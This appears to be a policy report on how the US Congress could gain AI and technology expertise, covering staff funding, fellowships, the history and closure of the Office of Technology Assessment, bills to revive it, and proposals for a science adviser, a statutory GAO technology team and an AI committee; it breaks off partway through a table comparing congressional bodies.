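After the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, Congress had more reason to write detailed statutes itself. Jim Saksa reported that conservative and liberal experts at a House hearing on the ruling all recommended more staff. Such recommendations usually leave much of the legislative content blank. A workable House version of each remedy might contain the following:

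| Element | Larger committee budgets | Higher pay ceiling | Technical posts | Experts on loan | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | House resolution and appropriation | Speaker's order | House rule | Provision in appropriations law | House rule |
| Who is bound | Committees | House offices | Standing committees | CRS and GAO | All House staff |
| Duty or power | May hire more people | May pay up to a new maximum | Shall employ two technical advisers, one chosen by the minority | Shall lend a specialist | Shall complete an AI course |
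| Trigger | A new Congress begins | An office sets a salary above the old limit | A new Congress begins | A committee asks | A person joins the staff |
| Enforcer | House Administration Committee | House payroll office | House Administration Committee | Appropriations committees | House Administration Committee |
| Money | New appropriation | Existing budgets | About $10 million a year | Borrowing committee repays the agency | Course fees and staff time |
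| Start date | January 2027 | Date in the order | January 2027 | October 2027 | July 2027 |
| Review or end date | January 2029 | Next order | January 2029 | Twelve months per loan | Review after two years |

**Larger committee budgets** are the furthest along, because appropriators have already put figures in a bill, though it does not require anyone to hire a technologist. Nehls notes that Rosa DeLauro, who is due to chair the House Appropriations Committee, has talked of building up the committee's capacity to investigate, so some of its increase may go there. The House can reserve a share of the new money for AI in the resolution that sets committee budgets.

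**A higher pay ceiling** is the easiest change because the Speaker can make it without a vote. It wouldn't help an office that has already spent its allowance, and some members won't want to explain to voters why an aide earns more than they do. A narrow exception for technical staff might be easier to defend. Britain made one for its AI Security Institute, which can exceed the usual civil service pay limits.

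**Reserving posts for technical staff** would prevent committees from spending the money on something else. Kornberg and Kinsella recommend more staff with specialized expertise, but a rule would also have to state how many, on which committees and with what qualifications. Two advisers on each of the 20 standing committees, at $250,000 apiece including benefits, would cost $10 million a year, or about 3% of the proposed House committee budget. The minority party should choose one of the two, or its members may not trust the advice. The qualification is the hardest part to draft. Requiring only "expertise in AI" could admit someone who has taken a weekend course, but requiring a doctorate would exclude many of the people who build AI systems.

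CRS used to lend specialists to committees. Kornberg and Kinsella wrote in 2023 that it no longer did, although House appropriators had recently explored reviving the practice. They also cite research in which even the most ideological staff trusted support agencies twice as much as outside groups that shared their politics, which is a good reason to borrow from CRS or GAO first. But every other office then loses that specialist for a year. Executive agencies have more AI experts to lend, but someone from the Commerce Department may hesitate to criticize a programme run by a boss they will soon return to.

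**Training** reaches the most people for the least money. Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, wants mandatory courses on AI and its safe use for all congressional staff, with special modules for committee lawyers, CRS analysts and legislative directors. In December 2025, Congress had no such institution-wide training, while New Jersey had trained almost 15,000 public employees. Noveck's proposal specifies who must attend but sets no start date, budget or penalty. The House could copy its existing rule requiring staff to take ethics training. A short course can teach an aide to use AI tools carefully and ask a company better questions, but not to check the answers.

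### Fellowships, and who pays for them

Fellowships get around the pay problem more quickly, because an outside organization pays the expert. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. A member gets someone who understands AI without spending any of the office allowance, which remains available for other staff.

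The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration, so it adds knowledge without adding staff. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, which holds dinners and expert sessions and takes participants to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The foundation's Samuel Hammond says technical talent is scarce everywhere in Congress, "but especially on the right".

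A few dozen fellows cannot make up for the missing staff. If fellowships placed 30 people a year in members' offices, about one office in 18 would have a fellow. Most would leave after a year, and their offices would have to start again with somebody new. The number of fellows who stay in Congress therefore matters more than the number placed.

Critics object that this funding gives donors influence over Congress. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows, some of whom worked for congressional committees that handle AI. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Critics worried that the fellows would steer Congress towards the donor's concern with catastrophic risk, and perhaps towards licensing rules that suit the leading companies. That December, Bordelon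 reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

Defenders reply that the member's office chooses the fellow, assigns the work and can ignore the advice. That addresses direct orders from a donor, but a donor can also have influence without giving instructions, by funding programmes that select people who already share its concerns.

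The defenders' better argument is that an office without a fellow is likely to hear from lobbyists instead. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million, according to Transformer, though not all of it concerned AI. A donor-funded fellow is probably more independent than a company's lobbyist. But the fellow stays in the office after a lobbyist's meeting would have ended and may help draft the bill, which is a strong reason for offices to publish who pays each fellow, where the fellow worked before and what stock they own.

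Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, especially when they lead technical people to stay in government, though he would rather Congress hired its own experts. But a fellow costs a member nothing, while a permanent specialist's salary comes out of the same allowance that pays the caseworkers.

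## What did the Office of Technology Assessment do, and why did it close?

Between 1974 and 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied new technologies for committees of both chambers of Congress. OTA had its own line in the legislative branch budget, so its technical experts' salaries did not come out of members' allowances.

### How Congress set it up

In the 1960s, Congress got most of its expert advice on space, energy and weapons from executive agencies. Kate Kohn points out in *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that the experts who testified for a programme were often the people who would spend the money. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, began proposing a congressional office of technology assessment in 1967. Some opponents expected an "Office of Technology Harassment" that would attack industry. The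 management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco, and others argued that nobody can know a technology's long-term effects. According to Keiper's *Science and Congress* (2005), Congress finally acted because it increasingly mistrusted the Johnson and Nixon administrations. It passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972, and the office opened in early 1974.

The Act put a board of six senators and six representatives in charge, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for a term of up to six years and could dismiss the director early. An advisory council of ten outsiders plus the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could comment on the work. According to CRS's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start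 a study. A chair could also request one on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee, but an ordinary member had no right to do so.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in its first year to $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, when it had a staff of about 200. The 750 reports its admirers often credit it with include background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings, and only a few hundred were book-length assessments.

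### One assessment, step by step

In the early 1990s, the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, wanted to spend $1.125 billion over five years to replace its old terminals with networked personal computers. The House Appropriations Committee asked OTA to review the plan.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* describes what normally happened after such a request. Staff checked that OTA had the resources for the study and that both parties were interested. The director then sent a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead. A project team did the research with help from contractors, and met two or three times with an advisory panel of experts and stakeholders. OTA chose panel members with conflicting views and did not ask them to agree. For a 1993 study of drug prices, it brought together drug company officials,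 activists and economists. Outside experts reviewed the draft, the director approved it, and the board authorized its release. An average assessment took 18 months and cost about $500,000 in 1994 dollars, according to *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (Graves 2018).

OTA held a workshop for its Social Security study. The participants included the officials in charge of the Social Security Administration's computers and finances, a leader of its employees' union, the head of a group for people who represent benefit claimants, two directors of state disability offices and an insurance executive.

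OTA published the result, *The Social Security Administration's Decentralized Computer Strategy*, in April 1994. It found the computers a sound choice but said the agency had not worked out how to use them to serve the public better. It then set out options for Congress, which had already appropriated $300 million. Congress could delay the purchase, let it proceed, or have the agency modify it. For the following year, Congress could provide nothing, $130 million without conditions, one or two years of money with conditions, or all of the remaining $825 million.

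OTA made its opinion of these options fairly clear without formally recommending any of them. It wrote that conditional funding should keep the programme on track, and that money for the years after 1996 was "not prudent at this time". Keiper reports that Congress worked from OTA's options and saved several hundred million dollars.

A study of lie detectors had a clearer effect on the law. After a committee asked about them in 1983, OTA reviewed the existing research and found no scientific support for using them to screen employees. In 1988 Congress strictly limited their use by employers, in large part because of these findings. Other links between reports and laws are weaker. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, an advocacy group's fact sheet, connects a 1994 report on the Kuwaiti oil fires with a 1998 bill for Gulf War veterans, but much else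 could have influenced Congress in those four years. Keiper thinks many OTA reports were forgettable. He also notes that OTA's influence is hard to trace because it sometimes persuaded Congress to do nothing.

### How it won trust, and from whom

In OTA's early years, several board members placed their own aides on its staff. Critics were especially suspicious of Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat who chaired the board for its first two years and again from 1977. That May, Daddario, OTA's first director, abruptly resigned. A Republican board member quit a week later, complaining that Kennedy had made the board a "one-man operation". Newspapers reported that Kennedy had pushed Daddario out to make room for a former aide, which both men denied.

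The next director, Russell Peterson, took control of hiring away from the board. When a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget over this, Peterson recalled answering, "I would rather have half the budget and a credible organization." He resigned in early 1979 after clashing with Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican board member, over a proposed study of population growth. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, stayed until 1993 and kept OTA from endorsing bills.

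In 1984, OTA published a background paper on President Reagan's plan for a defence against Soviet missiles. Its author, the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, thought a perfect defence too unlikely for national policy to depend on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons had three experts review it, and OTA refused the request after they advised against withdrawal. Erica Goldman calls this the test of OTA's independence in *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). In 1988, an Associated Press headline described OTA as a "nonpartisan player".

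Many Republicans drew the opposite lesson. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the three reviewers were already unsympathetic to missile defence and accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme. It had a point about procedure, because Carter's paper had skipped the usual advisory panel and did more than lay out options. OTA's fuller reports in 1985 and 1988 were also pessimistic, and Democrats used the second to argue for scaling back the programme. That year Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious".

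Republicans who worked closely with OTA tended to trust it more. Hatch, whose attacks had helped drive Peterson out, sponsored an amendment in 1995 to keep the office open.

### Did it save more than it cost?

Kennedy wrote in a farewell letter, printed in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), that OTA had saved the government money "many times over", but he gave no figures.

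The largest specific claim of savings came from Clyde Behney, who ran OTA's health, education and environment division. In 1989, health organizations and many members of Congress wanted Medicare to pay for cholesterol tests for older people. OTA estimated that the tests would cost $5 billion and could not show that they would improve anyone's health, and Congress declined to fund them. Behney estimated that this decision alone could have paid for OTA for 90 years. He also estimated that OTA spent less than $500 million in total, so even a tenth of the credit for the savings would have covered its costs. But the claim assumes that Congress would otherwise have spent the $5 billion. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that OTA's opinions in such cases were far from unique, so Congress might have heard the same advice elsewhere.

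OTA also shares credit for the Social Security savings with GAO, which had already found problems with the computer plan. The money Congress withheld in 1994 was saved only if Congress didn't provide it later. Still, if OTA deserved credit for 7% of a $300 million saving, that share would have paid for a year of its work.

OTA may well have saved more money than it cost, but the estimates came from people who had run the office or wanted to keep it, and they counted its successes. A proper audit would also subtract any spending that its reports encouraged. Savings are also a poor measure of OTA's value, since the lie-detector study, for example, mainly helped employees.

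### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. OTA closed on 29 September 1995. The Act stayed in force, and the U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* (2004) still contained the provision that the office "is hereby created". Members who want to reopen the office therefore need only an appropriation, although some would also rewrite the law.

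Closing OTA saved about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. In testimony that Graves quotes, David Mason of the Heritage Foundation told House appropriators that OTA did "good work and useful work". He wanted to abolish it anyway, because he thought cuts in Congress would make it easier to eliminate other government functions. This explains the timing of the closure, but not why Republicans eliminated OTA when they only shrank GAO and CRS.

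Their public explanation was that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on the legislative budget, said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could do the same work. GAO's later output is evidence against this. According to CRS, GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002 and had completed only 16 by the end of 2019. OTA in its prime published 20 to 30 reports a year.

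It is harder to assess whether Republicans acted because they thought OTA was politically biased, since they rarely gave that reason in public. Keiper reports that many of their leaders and staff privately thought OTA too liberal. Yet 48 House Republicans joined Democrats in supporting a plan by Amo Houghton, the Republican who then chaired OTA's board, to move a smaller OTA into CRS. The Senate Appropriations Committee reported that the House had adopted the transfer, but objected that a merger would damage CRS, and the final law left it out. Graves says that pressure from Republican leaders defeated the plan. Resentment over missile defence probably mattered to some of those leaders, but it clearly didn't unite the party.

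The complaint about speed was fair. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee in 1995, said that OTA's reports too often arrived after Congress had decided. A study requested a few months into a two-year Congress might appear just as that Congress ended. Former staff replied that OTA studied slow problems that came back to Congress year after year, and one compared them to termites in the basement. Slowness also can't have been the deciding reason for closing OTA, because after closing it, Congress at first ordered more studies from the National Academies, which were often slower. Speed would matter more for AI. In 2026 the Trump administration set up its system for controlling model releases in about ten weeks. An 18-month study begun on the first day would have had more than a year left when the system was in place.

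Goldman thinks OTA closed because too few members ever used it. Her argument relies on a framework by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice shapes decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and salient. Credible advice is technically sound, legitimate advice comes from a process that people on different sides accept as fair, and salient advice is relevant to a choice the user is facing. Improving one of these qualities usually damages another. OTA's opposing panellists, outside reviewers and bipartisan board made its work more credible and legitimate, but also slower. In Goldman's view, OTA never achieved salience.

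The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year, and in its busiest periods its staff testified more than once a week. When appropriators had to decide on a computer purchase for Social Security, they asked OTA about it and got an answer before the next year's budget. OTA was visible to committee leaders but not to most other members, who couldn't request a study. The 1992 and 1994 elections then brought in large groups of new members, many of whom hardly knew OTA existed.

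GAO also worked mainly for committee leaders and survived, which complicates this explanation. But Congress needs GAO's audits and CBO's cost estimates for its routine work, whereas no step in making a law required an OTA report. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, whose *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* is the main scholarly study of OTA, found that its role in policymaking was less formal and less established than those of the other support agencies.

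Bimber also links experts' behavior to the institution they serve. OTA answered to both parties and to many committees, so it had good reason to avoid taking sides, which won it respect but few committed defenders. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's backing. That seems doubtful, since its most prominent patrons were Democrats, who had just lost both chambers.

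The most convincing explanation is that the new majority wanted a visible cut, and OTA was the easiest agency to close. It was small, Congress could pass bills without it, and most members had never asked it for anything. But Kennedy wrote that its supporters had come up "a few votes short", so OTA might have survived if a few more members had found it useful.

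## What would the current proposals for a congressional technology office create?

On 29 October 2026, five House members introduced a bill to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and open it to ordinary members. Other reformers want to start sooner, by funding the office that the 1972 Act still provides for. A commission on biotechnology has drafted two more options: a science adviser for Congress, and a permanent place in law for the technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). (POPVOX Foundation's C-TECH proposal, which Wilson (2026) took to House appropriators in March, deals mainly with Congress's own use of AI.)

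### H.R. 10946, clause by clause

The bill is the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act (H.R. 10946). Its lead sponsor is Mark Takano, a California Democrat, joined by three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. In the sponsors' press release, Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Democrat Sean Casten explains his support by saying he feels able to evaluate energy technologies but can't claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene editing of wild species.

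Takano has sponsored versions of this bill since 2019. The last one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), amends the 1972 Act line by line and shows how most of the clauses would work. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports two provisions that the 2023 text lacked. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and experts on leave from other employers could serve for no more than a year.

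Both versions rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. The 1972 Act would stay in force wherever the bill doesn't amend it, so the office would keep its bipartisan board and its council of outside advisers. The 2023 text would also have the Speaker and the House minority leader jointly choose the board's House members, and the Senate's majority and minority leaders jointly choose its senators. Currently, the Speaker appoints the House members, and the Senate's president pro tempore, usually the majority's longest-serving senator, appoints the senators. The change would give the minority a real say but could leave seats empty if the leaders disagree.

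The biggest change in the 2023 text is that any member could request a study, including the nonvoting delegates from places such as Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C. Under the 1972 Act, an ordinary member has no right to do so. The board would review each request, and the office would then decide whether to take it on. The office could give priority to the subjects the board thought most important, and it would have to explain its decision to the member where practicable.

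The office would also have to try to carry out as many assessments for one party's members as for the other's. This protects the minority, but a party that disliked the office could hold down its output by requesting few assessments. The text requires this balance only "to the greatest extent practicable", so a sensible director could probably still meet the other party's requests.

Smaller requests would not go through the board. Staff could brief members, talk to them informally and help with the wording of bills, as long as they relied on existing research and their own expertise. They could also share preliminary findings from unfinished studies. These clauses and the new two-week deadline are the sponsors' response to critics who complained that OTA's reports arrived after Congress had voted.

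A member might use the service to examine a draft bill now in circulation. Kate Kohn of the Federation of American Scientists says lobbyists for AI companies are offering Congress a text that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The member could ask the office which of this year's AI incidents would have met that test and whether anyone can measure such a risk before a model's release, and a good analyst could answer in two weeks.

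OTA's full technology assessments took 18 months on average, so nobody could complete one in that time. The deadline presumably covers only questions. *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, a statement the Federation of American Scientists issued the day the bill appeared, describes a fast track for urgent problems alongside deeper studies of long-term ones.

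The office may still struggle to answer within two weeks. Congress has 541 members, counting the six who can't vote on the floor. If each asked one question every three months, the office would receive more than 40 questions a week. The 2023 text has a rule for choosing between requests for assessments but none for choosing between quick questions, so a busy office might meet the deadline by sending short answers.

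The borrowed experts could come from universities, companies or research institutes, and would bring recent knowledge of AI. Their employers would presumably hold their jobs for them, so Congress would not have to match what they could earn over a whole career. But an engineer on leave from Google or OpenAI might advise on a bill that binds the company they are about to rejoin. The 2023 text lets the board set the terms of these appointments, so the board could bar experts from working on matters that affect their employer. The one-year limit also means that someone who joins at the start of an 18-month assessment will leave before it ends.

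The office would have to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) to avoid "unnecessary duplication". The 2023 text doesn't specify which of them would take precedence if two wanted to do the same study. It requires the office to publish the findings of completed analyses, which the 1972 Act only permits. It also requires the board to report each year to the appropriators on the number of requests received and their outcomes, which would show them whether members were using the office.

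H.R. 10946 sets no budget, but the 1972 Act already authorizes whatever sums are necessary. If Congress passed the bill but appropriated no money, the renamed office would still have no staff.

### Restarting the office with money alone

Because the 1972 Act is still law, Congress could reopen OTA without H.R. 10946. The text needed could be a single line in a spending bill: "Office of Technology Assessment, salaries and expenses, $20,000,000." The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress would also have to revive the board and the advisory council that the Act requires. The Speaker and the president pro tempore would name the board, and the board would choose a director, who would start hiring.

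On 19 November, a coalition asked the four party leaders of the House and Senate for a congressional technology office. According to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), $20 million would pay for the first staff and a physical office. The signers include the heads of the Foundation for American Innovation and the Federation of American Scientists, the computer scientist Edward Felten, and Kevin Kosar. They disagree about how to govern new technology but agree that Congress needs its own experts to check facts such as whether a safety evaluation is reliable or whether a company could evade an export control. They saw December's spending bill as the first opportunity to fund the office.

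The practical advantage of this route is that Congress has to pass spending bills or parts of the government close, whereas a small technology bill can wait in committee for years. President Trump might veto a bill about OTA, but he is less likely to veto a large spending package over $20 million for the office.

The disadvantage is that the office's old rules would return with it, and ordinary members would again be unable to request studies. Appropriators could ease this problem with report language, the written guidance that accompanies a spending bill. It doesn't have the force of law, but agencies usually follow it because they want funding the next year. Appropriators might tell the director to brief any member who asks, or to consider members' ideas when proposing studies to the board.

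The coalition wants both routes at once. Its members praise H.R. 10946 but don't want funding to wait for it, and they suggest that the reopened office recommend changes to its own statute. Funding the office first seems right, because hiring a director and a first group of analysts takes many months under either version of the law, and Congress could change the rules on requests in that time.

### What each sum would buy

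Figures for the office's annual cost range from $6 million to around $100 million. Most of the variation comes from inflation and from whether the figure is for a new office or a full-sized one. The table assumes that an employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and that the office spends its whole budget on staff, which it could not do in practice.

| Annual sum | What it refers to | Staff at $250,000 each |
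|---|---|---|
| $6 million | Funding that the House passed in 2019, and a later request by supporters | 24 |
| $20 million | The coalition's request for a restart | 80 |
| $22 million | OTA's budget at closure, in the dollars of the time | About 200 actual staff in 1995 |
| $45 million or $48 million | The same budget in recent dollars | 180 to 192 |
| About $100 million | A high estimate for a modern equivalent | 400 |

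OTA's budget for fiscal year 1995 was $21.3 million, which people often round up to $22 million. Prices have slightly more than doubled since then, so the inflation-adjusted budget is about $45 million or $48 million, depending on the starting figure and which year's prices are used. The coalition uses the higher figure, but neither is an estimate of what a new office would need.

Inflation can't explain a $100 million budget. An office with that much money would have twice OTA's staff, pay its experts far more, or spend heavily on contractors and computing. The last is plausible for AI. OTA mostly reviewed others' research, but an office that wanted to test models itself would need a lot of computing power and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire.

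The $6 million figure began with a modest attempt to restart OTA. Cahlink (2019), in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, reported that House Democrats had included the money in their legislative spending bill for fiscal year 2020. The House passed it, but the final law left it out. When Will wrote about H.R. 10946 in early November, $6 million was still the latest request. That would pay for about two dozen people, enough to answer questions on AI and a few other subjects but not to also produce many long studies. OTA began in 1974 with $2 million, or roughly $13 million today, so the new office would start with less than half as much in real terms.

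### A science adviser for Congress

In 2018, Congress told CRS to hire the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that Congress chartered to advise on running government, to study whether the legislative branch needed a separate science office. The Academy's 2019 report recommended more work on science and technology at CRS and GAO, a new Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, and a council to coordinate them. The report did not compare this plan with reviving OTA, because Congress had been building up technology assessment at GAO since 2002, so it is weak evidence against a revival.

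The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to study how biotechnology affects national security, has drafted statutory text for part of that plan. Under NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), the committees that manage the House and Senate would recommend six candidates for Advisor, three from CRS and three from GAO's technology team. The Speaker and the president pro tempore would appoint one of them for a renewable five-year term. The Advisor would then choose a deputy from whichever agency the Advisor did not come from.

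NSCEB describes the office as a hub. If an aide wanted to know how AI might help someone design a dangerous virus, the office would find out whether CRS or GAO had already studied the question and put the aide in touch with the right analyst. It would do its own research only if neither agency covered the subject. It would also hold monthly briefings, help committees recruit technical advisers, lend them its own staff, and keep a database of science fellows. Any member or committee could ask it for help.

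One clause of the draft would require executive agencies to give the Advisor any information requested unless a law prohibited the disclosure. This could matter a great deal for AI. An Advisor could, for example, demand the administration's secret framework for access to new AI models. But the draft provides no subpoena power and no penalty for an agency that refuses, so a committee might have to step in.

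Other parts of the draft need work. It authorizes no specific sum and has no review date. It allows the office to use unpaid volunteers, who might also work for an employer with an interest in the subject, and it invites technology industry leaders to contribute to the monthly briefings without requiring anyone to present the other side. It also contains a cross-reference error that, read literally, gives the Speaker and the president pro tempore 90 days to carry out the paragraph on removing the Advisor. The intended reference must be to the paragraph on appointment.

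### A permanent place for GAO's technology team

GAO's technology team, formally called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, has grown beyond the 140 people GAO originally planned, but no statute requires GAO to keep it. NSCEB's second draft, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would order the comptroller general, who heads GAO, to "continue to operate" the team and to give its staff "complete research independence".

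Any member or committee could ask the team for work ranging from a short memorandum to a classified briefing. The team would watch for important trends in science and tell members at the start of each Congress which subjects it could analyze. GAO could hire AI specialists outside the ordinary civil service rules and bring in fellows for up to two years, twice as long as the borrowed experts in H.R. 10946 could stay. Fellows could not disclose commercially valuable information to the public, which might reassure companies whose models the team wanted to examine.

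Access for ordinary members would be a change, because GAO works mainly for committee leaders. But the staff would have these duties only as far as their funding allowed. The director could also organize the requests to handle them efficiently, so an overworked director could put committee chairs first.

The Act authorizes $13.4 million a year for ten years. It does not appropriate the money, though NSCEB's fact sheet says it does. Divided among the 157 people on the team in 2023, the amount is about $85,000 a person, which would not cover a specialist's salary and benefits. NSCEB probably intended the money to add to GAO's current spending, since it wants to build on the team's existing work. But the text authorizes the money for everything the team does, so an unfriendly appropriator could treat it as a ceiling on the team's whole budget.

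A year before the ten years ended, the comptroller general and the team's director would each report on whether the team was effective and still needed by Congress. H.R. 10946's predecessor has no such review. This draft, too, has a wrong cross-reference. Its funding clause cites subsection (h) for a date that is in subsection (j). House or Senate lawyers would probably correct both mistakes before anyone introduced the bills. NSCEB was still looking for sponsors in both chambers when it published its fact sheets in July 2026.

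### How the designs compare

| | H.R. 10946, with details from the 2023 text | OTA reopened with money alone | Science and Technology Advisor | GAO team in statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two weeks for questions | No deadline | Monthly briefings, no deadline for requests | "Timely" analysis, no deadline |
| Independence | Board with equal numbers from each party, chosen jointly by leaders | Board with equal numbers, chosen by the Speaker and president pro tempore | Advisor whom either chamber can remove | Research independence inside GAO |
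| Ordinary members | May request any service | No right to request a study | May request help | May request help, if funds allow |
| Duplication | Duty to coordinate with GAO and CRS | Depends on how the agencies divide the work | Sends questions to GAO and CRS first | Adds no new agency |
| Under a hostile majority | Congress can withhold its money | Congress can withhold its money | Congress can withhold its money, or one chamber can dismiss the Advisor | Congress can cut GAO's budget |

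H.R. 10946 has the only firm deadline, and it would give ordinary members a new office of their own. The bill's supporters and NSCEB disagree mainly about whether Congress needs a separate office. The coalition argues that the "culture, focus, and mission" of GAO and CRS will stop them from replacing OTA, but its letter gives no evidence about GAO's team. The Federation of American Scientists points out, more specifically, that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes and that CRS has to cover every subject before Congress. An auditor can tell a committee whether an agency spent its AI money properly. The committee may also want to know what AI systems will be able to do in three years, and GAO's team already does some of that work.

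GAO could check how federal agencies test and use AI while the new office helps members write laws for companies. Some overlap would be harmless, and a second opinion on a disputed safety test might be worth paying for. The greater danger is that appropriators would fund the new office by taking money from GAO. Congress would then have about as many experts as before, with the added expense of a second director.

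The Advisor's office would add the least expertise at first, because its two leaders would have to come from CRS and GAO. It would help most if members' main problem was finding the experts Congress already has. It would also be the least independent. The Speaker and the president pro tempore both normally belong to their chamber's majority, so the minority would have no vote on the appointment, and either chamber could dismiss the Advisor without giving a reason. The comptroller general, by contrast, serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by impeachment or by a joint resolution of Congress on grounds listed in law.

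Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, attributes OTA's eventual reputation for fairness to the separation between its board and its staff. The board stopped choosing both the employees and the advisory panels. H.R. 10946's predecessor would partly reverse this separation by having the board review every request for an assessment. The board would not decide which studies went ahead, but a director might hesitate to start one that six of the board's twelve members had criticized.

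A majority in both chambers could end an office built on any of these designs. OTA's statute did not protect it. GAO's team has some protection because Congress needs the rest of the agency for audits, but a majority can still cut its budget. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* describes a House draft budget that, according to the comptroller general at the time, would have forced GAO to "stop all technical assistance". The final law did not include that cut. House appropriators proposed another large cut for fiscal year 2027 and then dropped it, so GAO's wider usefulness does seem to help protect the team.

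To survive the same kind of attack, a new office would have to be useful to enough members. That is the best reason to prefer H.R. 10946's access rules to those of 1972. If a few hundred members of both parties have received quick, helpful answers from the office, more of them will object when somebody tries to close it.

### What happens when the 119th Congress ends

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that both chambers haven't passed by then dies. Takano could introduce the same text again the next day, but it would get a new number, the other sponsors would have to sign up again, and the House would have to send it back to committee. The 1972 Act doesn't expire, so supporters of an appropriation would only need to find another spending bill. The deadline would affect NSCEB's drafts only if somebody introduced them before then.

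H.R. 10946's predecessors all died in committee. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican for the first version, which died in the House Administration Committee. The 2022 version had 32 sponsors, all Democrats, and LegiScan records that it died there too. By 2023 the number of sponsors had fallen to 12. Takano's new bill again has a Republican sponsor, and Democrats will control the committee from January, but they also held the House and chaired the committee when the 2019 and 2022 versions died.

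## Should Congress set up a special committee or commission on AI?

A technology office could tell members what an AI bill would do but could not bring it to a vote. A committee normally does that, and Congress has divided AI among more than a dozen committees. In late 2026, several senators and policy experts proposed a new body to bring this work together, but they disagreed about whether it should be a select committee, a joint committee or an outside commission.

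### How Congress divides AI among its committees

Congress drew its committee boundaries around industries, agencies and kinds of law, and AI crosses most of them. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) lists committees in both chambers that handle part of AI policy. The House Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with "artificial intelligence" in its name, but it deals mainly with courts, copyright, patents and information technology. The House science committee handles CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models. In June 2026 the committee took up a bill to authorize CAISI, and its chair said in the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that CAISI should perhaps get more money than the bill proposed. The Appropriations Committee will decide how much it gets.

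The two chambers also divide jurisdiction differently. Export controls on AI chips fall under the Banking Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House. At a hearing that month, Elizabeth Warren and other members called for a markup of a bipartisan bill to keep advanced chips out of China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

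Suppose a bill would let CAISI test new models, make developers liable for harm, and restrict chip exports. In the House, the Speaker could send it to the Science, Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees, name one as primary, and set deadlines for the others. Each could hold its own hearings and rewrite its own part, and a chair who disliked the bill could hold it back until it was changed. The Senate normally sends a bill to a single committee, based on the bill's main subject. If that were the Commerce Committee, senators who knew little about chip exports would write the export rules, and the Banking Committee might object when the bill reached the floor. To avoid these problems, sponsors often cut a bill down until it fits one committee, which gets it moving faster but leaves the rest of the problem for another bill.

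Party leaders can get around committee boundaries when they want to. Semafor reported in September that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic AI risks. They didn't need a new committee because Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. But AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft before the public could read it, whereas a committee would have had to mark up the bill in public.

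### What each kind of body can do

The proposals use several names for new bodies, and the differences in their powers are large.

| Body | Who sits | Who creates it | Can it issue subpoenas? | Can it send a bill to the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus | Any members who join | The members themselves | No | No |
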